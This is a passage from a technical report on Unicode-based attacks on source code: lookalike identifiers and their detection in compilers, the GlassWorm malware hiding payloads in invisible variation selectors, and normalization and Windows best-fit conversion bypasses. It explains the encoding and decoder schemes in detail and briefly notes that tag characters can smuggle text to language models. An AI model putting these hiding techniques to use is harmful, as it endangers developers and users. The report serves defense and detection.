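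Restriction levels apply the script test with varying strictness. All but the least strict level also require every character to be in an identifier profile, if the tool uses one. Unicode's General Security Profile leaves out obsolete and specialized letters and default-ignorable characters, among others. It excludes U+01C3, a letter that represents a click sound and looks exactly like an exclamation mark. If a name ended with this letter just before an equals sign, the assignment would look like a test for "not equal".

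| Level | Scripts allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII-Only | ASCII characters | request |
| Single Script | One script or combined writing system | All-Cyrillic "scope" |
| Highly Restrictive | Also Latin with the scripts used for Chinese, Japanese or Korean | HTTPサーバ |
| Moderately Restrictive | Also Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic and Greek | HTTPसर्वर |
| Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture | HTTPЗапрос, "paypal" with Cyrillic а |
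| Unrestricted | Any mixture, including characters outside the profile | µs, with the micro sign |

HTTPЗапрос, which combines a Latin abbreviation with the Russian word for "request", is a sensible name in a Russian web server. It is at the same restriction level as the false "paypal", so no choice of level can allow one and reject the other. The all-Cyrillic "scope" is at a stricter level than both.

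The Bengali digit 4 looks like an ordinary 8, so the Unicode Consortium provides a separate test for names that mix digits from different number systems.

### Checking a name in chunks

The Unicode Consortium therefore advises against applying the mixed-script test to whole identifiers in code. It recommends first splitting each name into chunks at boundaries a reader can see. The splits fall at underscores and hyphens, between a lowercase letter and a following capital, and before a capital followed by a lowercase letter. The last rule splits HTTPЗапрос into HTTP and Запрос, each in one script.

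A chunk is "confusing" if it mixes scripts beyond what the Highly Restrictive level allows and looks the same as an acceptable string written entirely in one of those scripts. A chunk that exceeds that level but has no such lookalike is "visibly mixed-script", and the tool does not flag it.

| Chunk | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Строка with a Latin a at the end | Confusing | Looks like the all-Cyrillic word |
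| microb with a Canadian syllabic character for b | Confusing | Looks like the all-Latin word |
| Δt | Visibly mixed-script | Δ does not look Latin and t does not look Greek |
| HTTPसर्वर | Visibly mixed-script | Nobody would mistake one half for the script of the other |

The last example is a single chunk, because Devanagari has no capital letters to mark a boundary.

This method also catches the keyboard mistake described at the start of the report, in which HTTPОтвет ("HTTPResponse") gets a Latin O. The split falls just before the O, so the second chunk has one Latin letter followed by four Cyrillic ones and looks the same as an all-Cyrillic word. The check works without a correctly spelled copy of the name or a program that compiles, so an editor can run it as the programmer types.

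Chunks do not help detect names written entirely in Cyrillic. Finding those names still requires comparing skeletons, and a tool has to decide which names to compare.

### Which names to compare

The Unicode Consortium uses a C program in two files to describe three scopes for comparing identifiers. The first file, `bad_stdlib.c`, defines functions that look like the standard `isspace` and `exp` but are spelled entirely in Cyrillic. The `isspace` lookalike has an argument named with a Latin `c`. The second file, `main.c`, calls the real `isspace` and has two variables that look like `c`, one Latin and one Cyrillic.

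| Names compared | What the tool catches | What it misses or flags needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Within one file | The two variables in `main.c` | Misses both false functions |
| Across a workspace | The two variables and the false isspace | Misses the false exp, and flags the harmless argument c |
| Names visible from the same place in the program | The two variables and both false functions | Nothing in this example |

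A basic editor can compare the names in one file without analyzing the program. Comparing names across the workspace finds the false `isspace` because the real name appears in `main.c`. It misses the false `exp` because neither file uses the real `exp`, which is declared in a standard library outside the workspace.

To compare visible names, a tool must know which names are in scope at each point in the program. A compiler has this information, so it can include library functions and ignore local variables that are never in scope together. This approach is the most accurate and the hardest to build. The workspace check may be good enough in practice, because code that uses a library function normally contains its name, and a pair of lookalikes in unrelated places is still likely to be a mistake.

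A check that runs only after a successful build may stop an attacker, but it does not help a programmer whose code will not compile because of one Cyrillic letter.

A tool should also ignore differences between spellings that the language treats as equal. For example, Python treats a mathematical italic r and a plain r as the same variable. Such spellings can still mislead a reader, who may take one name for two. Capitalization can have the same effect in Ada, where so3 and SO3 are the same name. An example program from the Unicode Consortium uses them as the mathematical terms for two different kinds of matrix, and a variable declared with one gets the type defined for the other. The Consortium suggests a warning when a project spells the same name in different ways.

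Skeletons can find false comment endings as well. In this line of Java, the first apparent closing marker contains U+2217, a mathematical operator that looks like an asterisk:

```
/* Validate input \u{2217}/ input.requireNonNull(); /* Done */
```

Java ignores the whole line, including the check for a missing value. The Unicode Consortium recommends a warning whenever the skeleton of a comment's text contains the skeleton of its closing marker. It does not recommend this for strings, because they often contain curly quotation marks, which resemble the straight ones that end a string.

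### Rust's checks

Rust has four lints, or automated checks for suspicious code, that deal with identifiers. Rust's *non_ascii_idents.rs*, the part of the compiler that contains them, has these defaults:

| Lint | Default | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| `non_ascii_idents` | Off | Any name with a non-ASCII character |
| `uncommon_codepoints` | Warning | Characters outside the General Security Profile, such as the micro sign |
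| `confusable_idents` | Warning | Different names with the same skeleton |
| `mixed_script_confusables` | Warning | A script that appears only in the form of letters resembling those of another script |

A project can turn any of these into an error, but according to Rust's documentation, code that passes today could then fail with a later compiler because Unicode's data changes.

The `confusable_idents` lint is a workspace check because it works across a crate, Rust's unit of compilation. It exempts pairs of names that are both ASCII, so `PayPaI`, with a capital I in place of the final l, would pass alongside `PayPal`. Davis and colleagues took this exemption as a sign that source code may need a narrower definition of "confusable", since programmers often use fonts that make I and l, or O and 0, easy to tell apart.

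The `mixed_script_confusables` lint produced the warning in the sayHello test. It needs no second name for comparison and warns when the only Cyrillic letters in a crate's names are ones that look like letters from another script. If any name in the crate contains a Cyrillic letter without a lookalike, the lint treats the Cyrillic as intentional and does not warn about it. It therefore gives little protection to a project with Russian names. In such a project, the lint would not report a Latin name with one Cyrillic а, and `confusable_idents` would do so only if the all-Latin spelling also appeared in the crate.

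Rust can also miss lookalike names that mix left-to-right and right-to-left characters. Its skeleton function, in *confusable detection.rs*, decomposes the name, substitutes prototypes and decomposes again, but does not put the characters in display order. The names stored as "a, alef, 1" and "a, 1, alef" look the same on a left-to-right line but get different skeletons, so Rust gives no warning about the pair. The function also does not remove default-ignorable characters. This matters less, because they are outside the security profile and `uncommon_codepoints` reports any that the compiler accepts in a name.

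### Checks for other languages

The GCC project considered a similar warning for C and C++. On the day Boucher and Anderson published their work, Malcolm (2021) requested one in *Implement warning for homoglyphs in identifiers* and wrote a first version. In GCC's *Initial implementation of -Whomoglyph*, the warning points out the false sayHello, gives the code point of the Cyrillic letter and shows where the genuine name appeared.

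Jelinek (2021), in *Initial implementation of -Whomoglyph*, replied that the check was in the wrong part of the compiler. In his example, a function uses a variable called `scope`. A reader would expect this to be the variable in a particular namespace (a named group of definitions), but that variable's name is spelled in Cyrillic, so the compiler has to look elsewhere. Whether to warn about such a case depends on which names are visible at that point. GCC's request was still open in March 2026, with nobody assigned to it.

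For C++, the LLVM compiler project provides a similar check in a separate tool, clang-tidy. LLVM's *ConfusableIdentifierCheck.cpp*, in the version under development in December 2026, compares two names only when one is declared in a part of the program that contains the other, so it does not report lookalike local variables in unrelated functions. It also accounts for class inheritance. Unlike Rust's check, it has no exception for ASCII names, so it can report capital I and lowercase l as lookalikes.

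The skeleton in clang-tidy is simpler than Unicode's. It only substitutes prototypes, and according to a comment in the code, leaving out both decomposition steps can cause false alarms. It does not reorder the name for display either. A second check, LLVM's *misc-misleading-identifier*, reports every name that contains a right-to-left character. That would catch the pair Rust misses, but a programmer who writes names in Hebrew or Arabic would get a warning for each one.

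The evidence for Python, Go, Java and JavaScript comes from the 2021 tests, in which Python 3.7 and 3.9, Go 1.16, OpenJDK 16 and Node.js 16 all ran the sayHello program without reporting a problem. These results do not show how current compilers or separate checking tools handle such code.

An OCaml package that adds support for non-English names warns about confusable names and names that mix scripts without an underscore between them. Its author, Catherine "whitequark", came up with the idea that Unicode later developed into identifier chunks. PHP CS Fixer's `no_homoglyph_names` rule replaces lookalike letters automatically. PHP CS Fixer labels the rule risky because it can rename a class without renaming the file that holds it, and other code may still refer to the old name in a string.

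## Code hidden in invisible characters in packages and editor extensions

Besides lookalike letters, which readers mistake for other characters, attackers can use characters that readers don't see at all. A single invisible character can change one token, such as a name or a comment marker, in otherwise visible code. Thousands of them in a row can store a whole program inside what looks like an empty string. GlassWorm, a malware campaign discovered in October 2025, hid malicious code this way in software packages, code repositories and code editor extensions.

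### Changing a single token

The false comment ending described earlier needs only one invisible character, such as a zero-width space between the asterisk and the slash of `*/`. An invisible character can also be a complete variable name. The Hangul filler, U+3164, is a blank placeholder from Korean text encoding. Unicode classes it as a letter, so JavaScript accepts it as a name:

```
Displayed:  const { first,   } = guests;
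            const list = [first,   ];
Stored:     const { first, \u{3164} } = guests;
            const list = [first, \u{3164}];
```

JavaScript allows a comma after the last item in both places, so the displayed code is slightly untidy but valid. It appears to make a list of one guest, but the stored program takes a second value from `guests`, under the invisible name, and adds it to the list. If `guests` came from a website form, a visitor could add something to the list that no reviewer would expect.

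Variation selectors can alter a name in a similar way. Unicode's default rules allow all 256 of them after the first character of an identifier, and most have no visible effect in almost any context, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling* (2022). The Consortium recommends that case-sensitive languages treat names that differ only in these characters as distinct, so `total` and `total` followed by U+FE00 would be two variables. It recommends that case-insensitive languages ignore the characters.

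### Storing a whole program

The variation selectors come in two ranges, 16 from U+FE00 to U+FE0F and 240 from U+E0100 to U+E01EF. A byte also has 256 possible values, so every value can have a selector of its own. In the usual scheme, the first range stands for the values 0 to 15 and the second for 16 to 255. To hide the word "Hi", a program takes the ASCII value of each letter, subtracts 16 and counts that far into the second range:

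| | H | i |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII value | 72 | 105 |
| Minus 16 | 56 (hexadecimal 38) | 89 (hexadecimal 59) |
| Variation selector | U+E0138 | U+E0159 |
| UTF-8 bytes | F3 A0 84 B8 | F3 A0 85 99 |

The hidden word takes eight bytes in the file instead of two. Program text also grows about fourfold, because every printable ASCII character has a value of at least 32 and so falls in the second range.

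Butler explained in *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji* (February 2025) that any Unicode character can carry hidden data, which survives copying and pasting. Software is supposed to preserve variation selectors even when it cannot interpret them, so that old programs do not damage text written for newer ones (Butler, quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Tag characters can also hide ASCII text, and some language models can read it.

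A program stored this way does not run on its own, because JavaScript treats the selectors in a string as data. An attacker also has to add a decoder and a call that runs the decoder's output. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026), an analysis for the security company Aikido, includes a decoder a few lines long. The decoder subtracts from each code point the start of its range, adds 16 if the code point is in the second range, and joins the resulting bytes into text. The attacker's code then passes the text to `eval`, which runs a string as JavaScript code.

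Only the payload is invisible. The decoder and the call to `eval` are ordinary visible text, so a reviewer who reads them can see that the code executes the contents of an apparently empty string, but cannot tell what the hidden program does.

Several analysts mistakenly call the hidden variation selectors "private use" characters. Renderers are supposed to show a visible substitute for an unknown private-use character, but not for a variation selector. A scanner that looked only for private-use characters would also miss every code point that Makari's decoder reads.

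### The first packages on npm

Aikido found the earliest known malicious packages of this kind less than six weeks after Butler's article. They were on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In *You're Invited*, Eriksen describes how Aikido's scanner flagged a package called `os-info-checker-es6` on March 19, 2025, because a visible script ran during installation and passed decoded text to `eval`. The text to be decoded looked like a single vertical bar until Aikido's analysts copied the script into another editor, which showed the other characters.

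The hidden program only printed the word "Check". *Sophisticated NPM Attack Leveraging Unicode Steganography and Google Calendar C2* describes how Veracode, another security company, recovered the same program without the attacker's decoder. The company tried small shifts on the last byte of each code point until the result was readable, at an offset of 16. The scheme is simple enough that anyone who notices the characters can undo it.

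Four other packages listed `os-info-checker-es6` as a dependency, but none of them called its decoder. A new version released on May 7, 2025 contained a much longer hidden string, which decoded to a program that read a web address from the title of a Google Calendar event and downloaded more code from there. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Veracode saw a progression from "apparent testing to deploying a multi-stage malware". However, Eriksen noticed that the attacker had commented out the `eval` line, so this version would not have run the hidden program.

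Eriksen concluded that the disguise made the package easier to catch, because hiding data in unprintable characters is unusual enough to stand out.

### GlassWorm in editor extensions

In October 2025 the same method appeared in extensions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Koi Security, which discovered the campaign and named it GlassWorm, lists one affected extension on Microsoft's marketplace and 13, in 15 malicious versions, on Open VSX, an open-source alternative that the Eclipse Foundation maintains.

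Koi Security's software first detected abnormal behavior in an extension called CodeJoy, according to iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*. The article gives a total of seven extensions and more than 10,700 downloads for the first day, October 17. The download count, which does not measure infected machines, soon rose to about 35,800. heise online's *Open VSX* reports that the Eclipse Foundation called this figure exaggerated because many of the downloads came from bots and tricks to make extensions look popular.

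Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* analyzes the malware. One file contains 6,492 invisible characters. The first is U+E0154, which decodes to 100, the ASCII value of the letter d. The first ten decode to `dmFyIF9fY3`. This is Base64, a common way of writing data in ASCII, and it decodes to `var __c`, the start of a JavaScript variable declaration. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so the hidden program was a little under 4,900 bytes long. The invisible characters encoding it took up almost 26,000 bytes in the file.

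That program was only a loader. It looked up a server address in a note attached to a transaction on the Solana blockchain, then downloaded the rest of the malware. The downloaded code stole developers' passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency, and let the attacker control the machine remotely. The extension never contained this code, so a reviewer who decoded every invisible character would have found only the instructions for fetching it.

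The decoder was a short JavaScript file on macOS, but on Windows and Linux it was a compiled module, which a reviewer cannot simply read. Someone uploaded the compiled modules on March 23, 2025 to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. None of those programs flagged them until October 22. Endor Labs suggests that the attacker reused existing tools. The upload came four days after Aikido found `os-info-checker-es6`, which also shipped with a compiled decoder, so the modules may well date from that earlier campaign.

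Koi Security described GlassWorm as the first worm to target extensions for Visual Studio Code. It said the malware used stolen credentials to infect more extensions automatically, and that each new victim became a source of further infections. Barbero (2025), in *Open VSX security update, October 2025*, said on behalf of the Eclipse Foundation that GlassWorm was not self-replicating. Endor Labs' analysis fits Barbero's account better. The remote-control program it describes has commands for starting and stopping a hidden desktop and a network relay, and for running any JavaScript the attacker sends, but no dedicated command for publishing extensions. The attacker could have used the JavaScript command or the stolen credentials to spread the malware, but would have had to decide to do so each time.

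### The campaign after October 2025

Makari reports that the attackers had moved on to GitHub repositories by October 31, 2025. A much larger wave followed between March 3 and March 9, 2026. Makari searched GitHub for the text of the decoder and found 151 matching repositories, including one from Wasmer and one from the organization behind the coding agent OpenCode. The total was probably higher, because many affected repositories had already disappeared. On March 12, the same technique appeared in two npm packages and a Visual Studio Code extension.

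The attackers surrounded the hidden code with believable changes, such as small bug fixes and documentation edits, written in each project's style. Makari argues that nobody could have written more than 151 of these by hand, and suggests that the attackers either used AI or adapted earlier changes from the same projects. The summary in Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* gave only the AI explanation, which makes that explanation seem more certain than it is.

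In March 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Socket had found at least 72 more malicious extensions on Open VSX since January 31, a figure often cited alongside the 151 repositories. Many of these extensions were harmless when first installed. A later update then listed another extension as a dependency, which caused the editor to install that extension and the GlassWorm loader it contained. According to daily.dev's summary of Socket's report, the code is disguised with RC4 encryption and Base64 encoding. The summary does not mention invisible characters, so the 72 extensions are evidence that GlassWorm continued, but not that it still used invisible characters.

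SC Media reported that the next group, of 73 extensions, relied on similar delayed updates or downloaded the malware from elsewhere. The attacker again had less need to hide a program in the extension's own code. An earlier wave is harder to classify. ThaiCERT's *GlassWorm Returns with Over 24 Malicious Extensions Targeting Developers* (2025) describes extensions on both marketplaces that imitated popular developer tools such as Flutter and React, and connects them to GlassWorm through its use of the Solana blockchain.

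Invisible programs continued to appear on npm, however. OSV's *MAL-2026-12337* (2026), an entry in an open database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes a package that claimed to work with a bot-detection system from Akamai, an internet services company. One of the package's files contained a comment full of variation selectors. A second file read the first as text, decoded the comment and ran the result when a program called the package's main function. The decoder used `new Function` instead of `eval`; both are JavaScript features that turn text into code.

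OSV's *MAL-2026-14065* (2026) describes another fake Akamai package built in the same way. The entry calls some of the hidden characters tag characters, but both ranges it gives contain only variation selectors. Both packages also read a Google Calendar feed, as the 2025 malware did, but this is weak evidence of a common author because analysts had by then published the method in detail.

Moving the payload into a comment makes manual review harder because the decoder is in a separate file. The comment in the first file looks empty, and the second file contains a decoder but nothing suspicious for it to decode.

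### What editors displayed

Makari writes that the characters are invisible in virtually every editor, terminal and code review tool. Endor Labs shows the payload file in Visual Studio Code, where the hidden string looks empty, next to the same file in a hex editor, which lists every byte. In January 2024, however, the Unicode Consortium had cited Visual Studio Code as an editor that makes variation selectors visible by outlining the character they belong to.

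These accounts may be compatible. In the Unicode Consortium's example, one selector follows a plus sign, and the outline surrounds the sign. In a long run of selectors, they all belong to the visible character just before the run, which in an apparently empty string is the opening quotation mark. An editor that followed the suggestion exactly could draw one small box around that quotation mark and show no other sign of 6,492 hidden characters. Different versions or settings of the editor could also explain the discrepancy, and Endor Labs does not say which it used.

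Either way, "virtually every editor" is too strong, since Eriksen's team exposed the characters just by opening the script in a different one. Whether the characters are visible matters more for the GitHub repositories, where a maintainer might review the change, than for extensions, since few people open an extension's source code before installing it.

Unicode 18.0's advice to make improper variation selectors visible follows a March 2026 proposal, *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026). Under the proposal, a selector is misplaced if it does not directly follow a character that it could modify, and another selector does not count as one. A renderer would draw each misplaced selector as a missing glyph, usually a box. In the GlassWorm string, the first selector after the quotation mark would stay invisible and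 the other 6,491 would become boxes.

An attacker could get around this rule by placing one selector after each letter of a long comment, because every selector would then be in a permitted position. This requires a visible character for every hidden one, so a payload the size of GlassWorm's would need a comment of about 6,500 characters, or roughly two or three printed pages.

The proposal also covers some tricks confined to a single token. It treats a Hangul filler with no Korean letter next to it as misplaced, so the invisible variable name in the guest list would appear as a box. But a lone zero-width space inside a comment marker meets none of the proposed criteria and would remain invisible.

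### Finding hidden programs

Software can find a program stored in invisible characters much more easily than an altered token, because the program needs so many characters. A scanner by the developer visagansp counts variation selectors, and treats three on one line as suspicious and ten in a JavaScript or TypeScript file as critical. According to visagansp, legitimate code has zero to two, while GlassWorm payloads have hundreds.

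Those thresholds are low for some real projects. Many emoji, including the red heart, normally end with the selector U+FE0F, so a file with a list of emoji can easily contain ten selectors. Japanese names can contain selectors too. Counting only selectors that directly follow one another would avoid most of these false alarms, since two in a row serve no purpose in ordinary text. But it would miss a payload whose selectors an attacker spread through a comment, which a whole-file total would catch.

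The scanner's second test checks for the decoder. Code that contains the number FE00, or that reads code points near a group of invisible characters, probably decodes those characters. A third test checks for `eval`. Makari found the 151 repositories by searching for the decoder, without examining the hidden strings.

Attackers can easily evade a search for one decoder's text. The October extensions had compiled decoders on Windows and Linux, the fake Akamai packages kept the decoder and the payload in separate files, and an attacker can write FE00 as the decimal number 65024. Counting variation selectors is harder to evade, as long as the payload consists of them. A scanner that uses both methods and checks dependencies can also catch an attack in which one part is missing, like the npm packages that depended on `os-info-checker-es6` but had no hidden text themselves.

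Analysts found the invisible characters in the first npm package only after its visible code led them to look, and those in CodeJoy only after noticing its suspicious behavior.

### What the registries changed

The October attack relied on leaked publishing tokens as well as invisible text. These tokens work like passwords for uploading extensions, and developers had accidentally left them in public repositories. The security company Wiz reported the leak to Open VSX, and GlassWorm's operators used some of the tokens to publish malicious versions. Barbero says nobody had broken into Open VSX itself.

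Open VSX revoked the tokens, removed the affected extensions and declared the incident closed on October 21, 2025. It also worked with Microsoft's security team to give new tokens a recognizable prefix, so that automated searches of public repositories can find leaked tokens more easily. Techzine reported two further changes, a security scan when someone publishes an extension and an agreement to share information with other marketplaces.

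A scan at publication is well suited to the October extensions, which carried thousands of variation selectors in their own files. It is less useful against the extensions Socket found in 2026, because many were clean when first published, and the update that made them dangerous could add just one dependency. In its summary, daily.dev recommends comparing each version's manifest, the file that lists an extension's dependencies, with the previous one.

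## When the string checked is not the string used

A scanner may find every hidden character in a file, and a reviewer may read every visible one correctly, but neither check helps if another program later changes the text. Programs routinely merge different representations of the same letter, turn capitals into lowercase, drop invisible characters and convert text to older encodings.

### Normalization and case folding

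Unicode often has more than one way to store the same text. Whistler (2026), in *Unicode Normalization Forms*, distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look and behave the same. For example, Ç can be one code point or a C followed by a combining cedilla. Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that share a basic identity but may look different, such as a circled 1 and a plain 1.

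Unicode defines four forms of normalization. The letter ẛ, a long s with a dot above from older Irish printing, comes out differently in each:

| Form | Method | Result for ẛ (U+1E9B) |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | Canonical decomposition | Long s (U+017F), then a combining dot (U+0307) |
| NFC | Canonical decomposition, then composition | ẛ (U+1E9B) |
| NFKD | Compatibility decomposition | Ordinary s, then a combining dot |
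| NFKC | Compatibility decomposition, then composition | ṡ (U+1E61) |

The K stands for compatibility, since C already stands for composition. All four forms also sort combining marks, so a q with one dot above and one below gives the same result whichever dot the writer typed first.

NFC and NFD should not change how text looks, but NFKC and NFKD can change its meaning. For example, they turn 2⁵ into 25. Whistler compares NFKC and NFKD to converting text to capitals, which is useful for some purposes but unsuitable for text in general. None of the four forms changes ASCII text.

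Case folding removes differences in capitalization, mostly by converting letters to lowercase. It can also change the length of a string. For example, the German letter ß folds to ss. Some programs also delete default-ignorable characters before comparing strings. Unicode's NFKC_Casefold operation combines this deletion with case folding and NFKC.

### Checking before converting

Suppose that a program checks a string s, and a later component applies a conversion f and acts on the result, f(s). The check is then of little use unless s and f(s) are the same. Davis and Suignard (2012), in *Proposed Update Unicode Technical Report #36*, describe a "gatekeeper" that blocks the word "delete" because other parts of the system treat it as sensitive. Several conversions can produce the word after the check:

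| String checked | Later conversion | String used |
|---|---|---|
| DELETE | Case folding | delete |
| ⓓⓔⓛⓔⓣⓔ | NFKC | delete |
| dⓔlete | Conversion to an older encoding that has no ⓔ and substitutes e | delete |
| de\u{FFFF}lete | Removal of code points that never represent text | delete |

A person can read the word in the first three strings, even in capitals or circled letters, but the strings get past the gatekeeper because it compares code points.

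UTF-8 once allowed a similar trick. A backslash is the single byte 5C, but some decoders also accepted the two bytes C1 9C as a backslash. A filter that looked only for 5C would miss the longer version, and the decoder would then turn it into the backslash that the filter was supposed to stop. Unicode 3.1 forbade decoders from accepting such sequences.

The remedy is to convert the string first, check the converted string f(s), and pass on exactly that string. Microsoft's *Security Considerations* gives the example of a web form that accepts a file name but not a path. If the form tests for colons and backslashes before applying NFKC, full-width versions of both characters pass the test, and NFKC then converts them to ordinary ones. An AI agent tool would make the same mistake if it trimmed spaces from a command after checking it.

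Joining two normalized strings can produce a string that is not normalized. The letter a and a combining circumflex are each in NFC, but together they are not, and a later normalization would merge them into â. The program therefore has to normalize and check the whole string after joining its parts. It also has to apply length limits to the final form, because normalization can lengthen a string. NFKC expands the single character U+FDFA, an Arabic phrase, to 18 characters.

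Davis and Suignard recommend that a converter replace a character it cannot handle with U+FFFD, a visible replacement character, instead of deleting it. In the last row of the table, this would keep the two halves of "delete" apart.

### Conversions that change their own output

Checking f(s) is still not enough if another component applies f again and gets a different result. A conversion is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, so that f(f(s)) = f(s). Converting English letters to lowercase is idempotent, since "BigBird" becomes "bigbird" and then stays the same.

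In 2013, Spotify described how it had relied on a conversion that lacked this property. Some years earlier, on Good Friday, a user wrote on its support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum manager challenged him to take over the manager's own account, and within minutes it had a new playlist and a new password.

Spotify converted each username to a standard form so that two people could not register "BigBird" and "bigbird". It used a function from Twisted, a Python networking library, which handled some raised capital letters badly:

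| | Username |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the user | ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ |
| After one conversion | BIGBIRD |
| After two conversions | bigbird |

Registration converted the name once and found that nobody had "BIGBIRD", so it created the account. A password reset request also converted the name once, and Spotify sent the link to the new account's owner. When that owner used the link, the system converted the name again and changed the password for "bigbird", which belonged to someone else.

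The function followed a specification written for Unicode 3.2, which did not include these raised letters. With Python 2.4, Twisted had correctly rejected them. Python 2.5 changed a standard module so that the function no longer raised an error and instead returned a wrong result. Spotify fixed this by running the conversion twice and rejecting any name for which the two results differed. This works without knowing which characters cause trouble, because a name that the second pass leaves unchanged will also be unchanged by any further passes. Before version 7.0, applying Unicode's own data for detecting lookalikes twice could also give a different result from applying it once.

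### File systems that merge names

Sometimes the final string exists only inside a file system, where the program doing the check cannot easily inspect it. The version control program Git keeps a repository's settings in `.git/config`, and those settings can name programs for Git to run. Git therefore has to prevent a downloaded project from supplying its own version of this file.

Hamano (2014), in *[ANNOUNCE] Git v2.2.1 (and updates to older maintenance tracks)*, announced a fix in December 2014 for CVE-2014-9390, which let a project do this on Windows and macOS. HFS+, then the usual Mac file system, ignored certain code points in file names. Git treated `.g\u{200C}it/config` as an unrelated path, but HFS+ treated it as `.git/config`. A name with a capital letter, such as `.Git/config`, worked the same way on file systems that ignore case, and Windows accepted `git~1` as another name for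 `.git`.

Git now rejects these names on the affected systems, so it has to predict how each file system will interpret them. It can also reject them on other systems. Linux was not usually vulnerable, but a Linux server could pass a harmful project to someone using a Mac, so Hamano strongly encouraged hosting services to update too.

A similar mismatch in 2026 came from choosing the wrong conversion. *CVE-2026-23950 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in node-tar, a JavaScript package that unpacks archives. For speed, node-tar handles several files at once, with a lock to prevent two operations on the same path from overlapping. It compared paths in NFD, which keeps ß and ss distinct. The Mac file system APFS treated names that differed only in this way as the same, so node-tar could process two entries for one file at the same time. A malicious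 archive could use this, with a symbolic link (an entry that redirects to another path), to overwrite files it should not have been able to reach.

Version 7.5.4 converts paths to NFKD, then to lowercase, then to uppercase. The uppercase step merges ß and ss, since both become SS. No normalization form does this, although NVD describes the flaw mainly as a normalization problem. The lowercase step handles the rare capital ẞ, which uppercasing alone would leave unchanged.

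### Windows code pages

Windows stores command lines in a Unicode encoding, but many programs still read them in an older regional character set, called a code page. If the code page lacks a character, Windows may substitute one that seems similar, a practice called best-fit conversion. On an English-language system, √π⁷≤∞ becomes vp7=8. The results vary by region. A yen sign becomes a backslash on the Japanese code page and a Y on the Central European one.

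Tsai and Splitline (2025), in *WorstFit*, showed that this conversion can undo correct escaping, the step in which one program marks special characters so that another will treat them as ordinary text. Windows passes all of a program's arguments as one string, which the receiving program splits up again. A full-width quotation mark, U+FF02, can change where it splits them:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
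| One argument from the calling program | foo\u{FF02} \u{FF02}bar |
| Command line after escaping | "foo\u{FF02} \u{FF02}bar" |
| Command line after best-fit conversion | "foo" "bar" |
| Arguments in the receiving program | foo and bar |

The argument contains no ordinary quotation marks for the calling program to escape, so the program does nothing wrong at that stage. Windows creates the quotation marks later. If the second argument is an option instead of a harmless word, the receiving program may do something the caller did not intend.

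The research began with PHP, a language for building websites. In 2012 its developers fixed a flaw by making PHP ignore command-line options when a web request's query started with a hyphen. On Chinese and Japanese code pages, Windows converts the soft hyphen, U+00AD, to an ordinary hyphen. A query that started with a soft hyphen therefore passed PHP's check, but the code that read the options received an ordinary hyphen. Tsai and Splitline found this bypass 12 years after the fix.

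They list reports to the suppliers of 14 programs. Four led to CVEs, and five ended in a refusal to fix the problem. The author of curl, a download tool, called it "a victim here, not the responsible party." Microsoft argued that the vulnerability is really in any application that puts untrusted input into a command line. That is hard to accept when the application has escaped the input according to Microsoft's own rules. An application could refuse all non-ASCII arguments, but it would then reject many people's file names.

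The receiving program can avoid the problem by reading the Unicode command line, as Microsoft's own build of curl does, but changing an existing program to do this can mean rewriting all the code that handles arguments. Microsoft's *GetCommandLineA function (processenv.h)* now warns that the conversion can alter file names and turn file arguments into options. It recommends using the Unicode version of the function or, on Windows version 1903 or later, setting the program's code page to UTF-8.

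NVD's *CVE-2025-71316 Detail*, published in June 2026, describes the same fault in sqldiff.exe, a tool for comparing SQLite databases. The tool's developers fixed the fault around December 26, 2025, almost a year after Tsai and Splitline's article.

### When two spellings are the same variable

Programming languages also have to decide which names are equivalent. The Unicode Consortium shows what can happen when a language changes its answer, with a C++ program that prints documents and counts their lines. It has two counters, both apparently called `lignes_imprimées` ("lines printed"). One uses the single character é, and the other uses an e followed by a combining accent. Here is an outline, with the name shortened:

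```
int imprime\u{301}es = 0;                // total
for each document {
  int imprim\u{E9}es = document.size();  // lines in this document
  for each line {
    print the line;
    ++imprime\u{301}es;                  // add one to the total
  }
  report imprim\u{E9}es;
}
report imprime\u{301}es;
```

If the compiler does not normalize names, these are two variables and the program works. If it does, the counter inside the loop hides the one outside, so each printed line adds to the document's own count. For documents of three and two lines, the results are:

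| | First document | Second document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalization | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| With normalization | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The source code is the same in both cases, and both versions compile. The Unicode Consortium recommends that a language changing its rules should first warn about names that the old and new rules treat differently. An editor that normalizes a file when saving it could cause the same error in a language that does not normalize names.

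The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for case-sensitive languages. Programmers using these languages expect two names to be the same only if they look the same, and canonical equivalence is meant to guarantee this. For case-insensitive languages, the Consortium recommends NFKC with full case folding, and ignoring default-ignorable characters. These languages already treat SO and so as the same name even though they look different, so they should also treat so in bold Gothic letters as that name.

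Python departs from this advice. It is case-sensitive but uses NFKC, which is why it treats the mathematical italic r mentioned earlier as a plain r. JavaScript does not normalize names at all, and Rust uses NFC:

| Pair of names | JavaScript | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point or two | Different | Same | Same |
| file, with separate or joined "fi" | Different | Different | Same |
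| port, with a Latin or Cyrillic o | Different | Different | Different |

Python's normalization of names helps someone who accidentally types a name in full-width letters on a Japanese keyboard, because the name still refers to the intended variable. But a plain text search for `file` can miss places where the name is written in full-width letters. A tool that looks for forbidden names in Python code has to normalize the names in the code before checking them. It should not normalize the whole file, because Python leaves the contents of strings as they are.

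### Why lookalikes survive normalization

Normalization removes some lookalikes. It converts the two spellings of é to one, and the ohm sign to a Greek omega. But equivalence depends on a character's identity rather than its shape, so in Davis and Suignard's example, "top.com" with a Greek omicron remains a different domain name from the all-Latin version, even after NFKC.

The skeleton described earlier does compare shapes, so it often gives a different result from NFKC:

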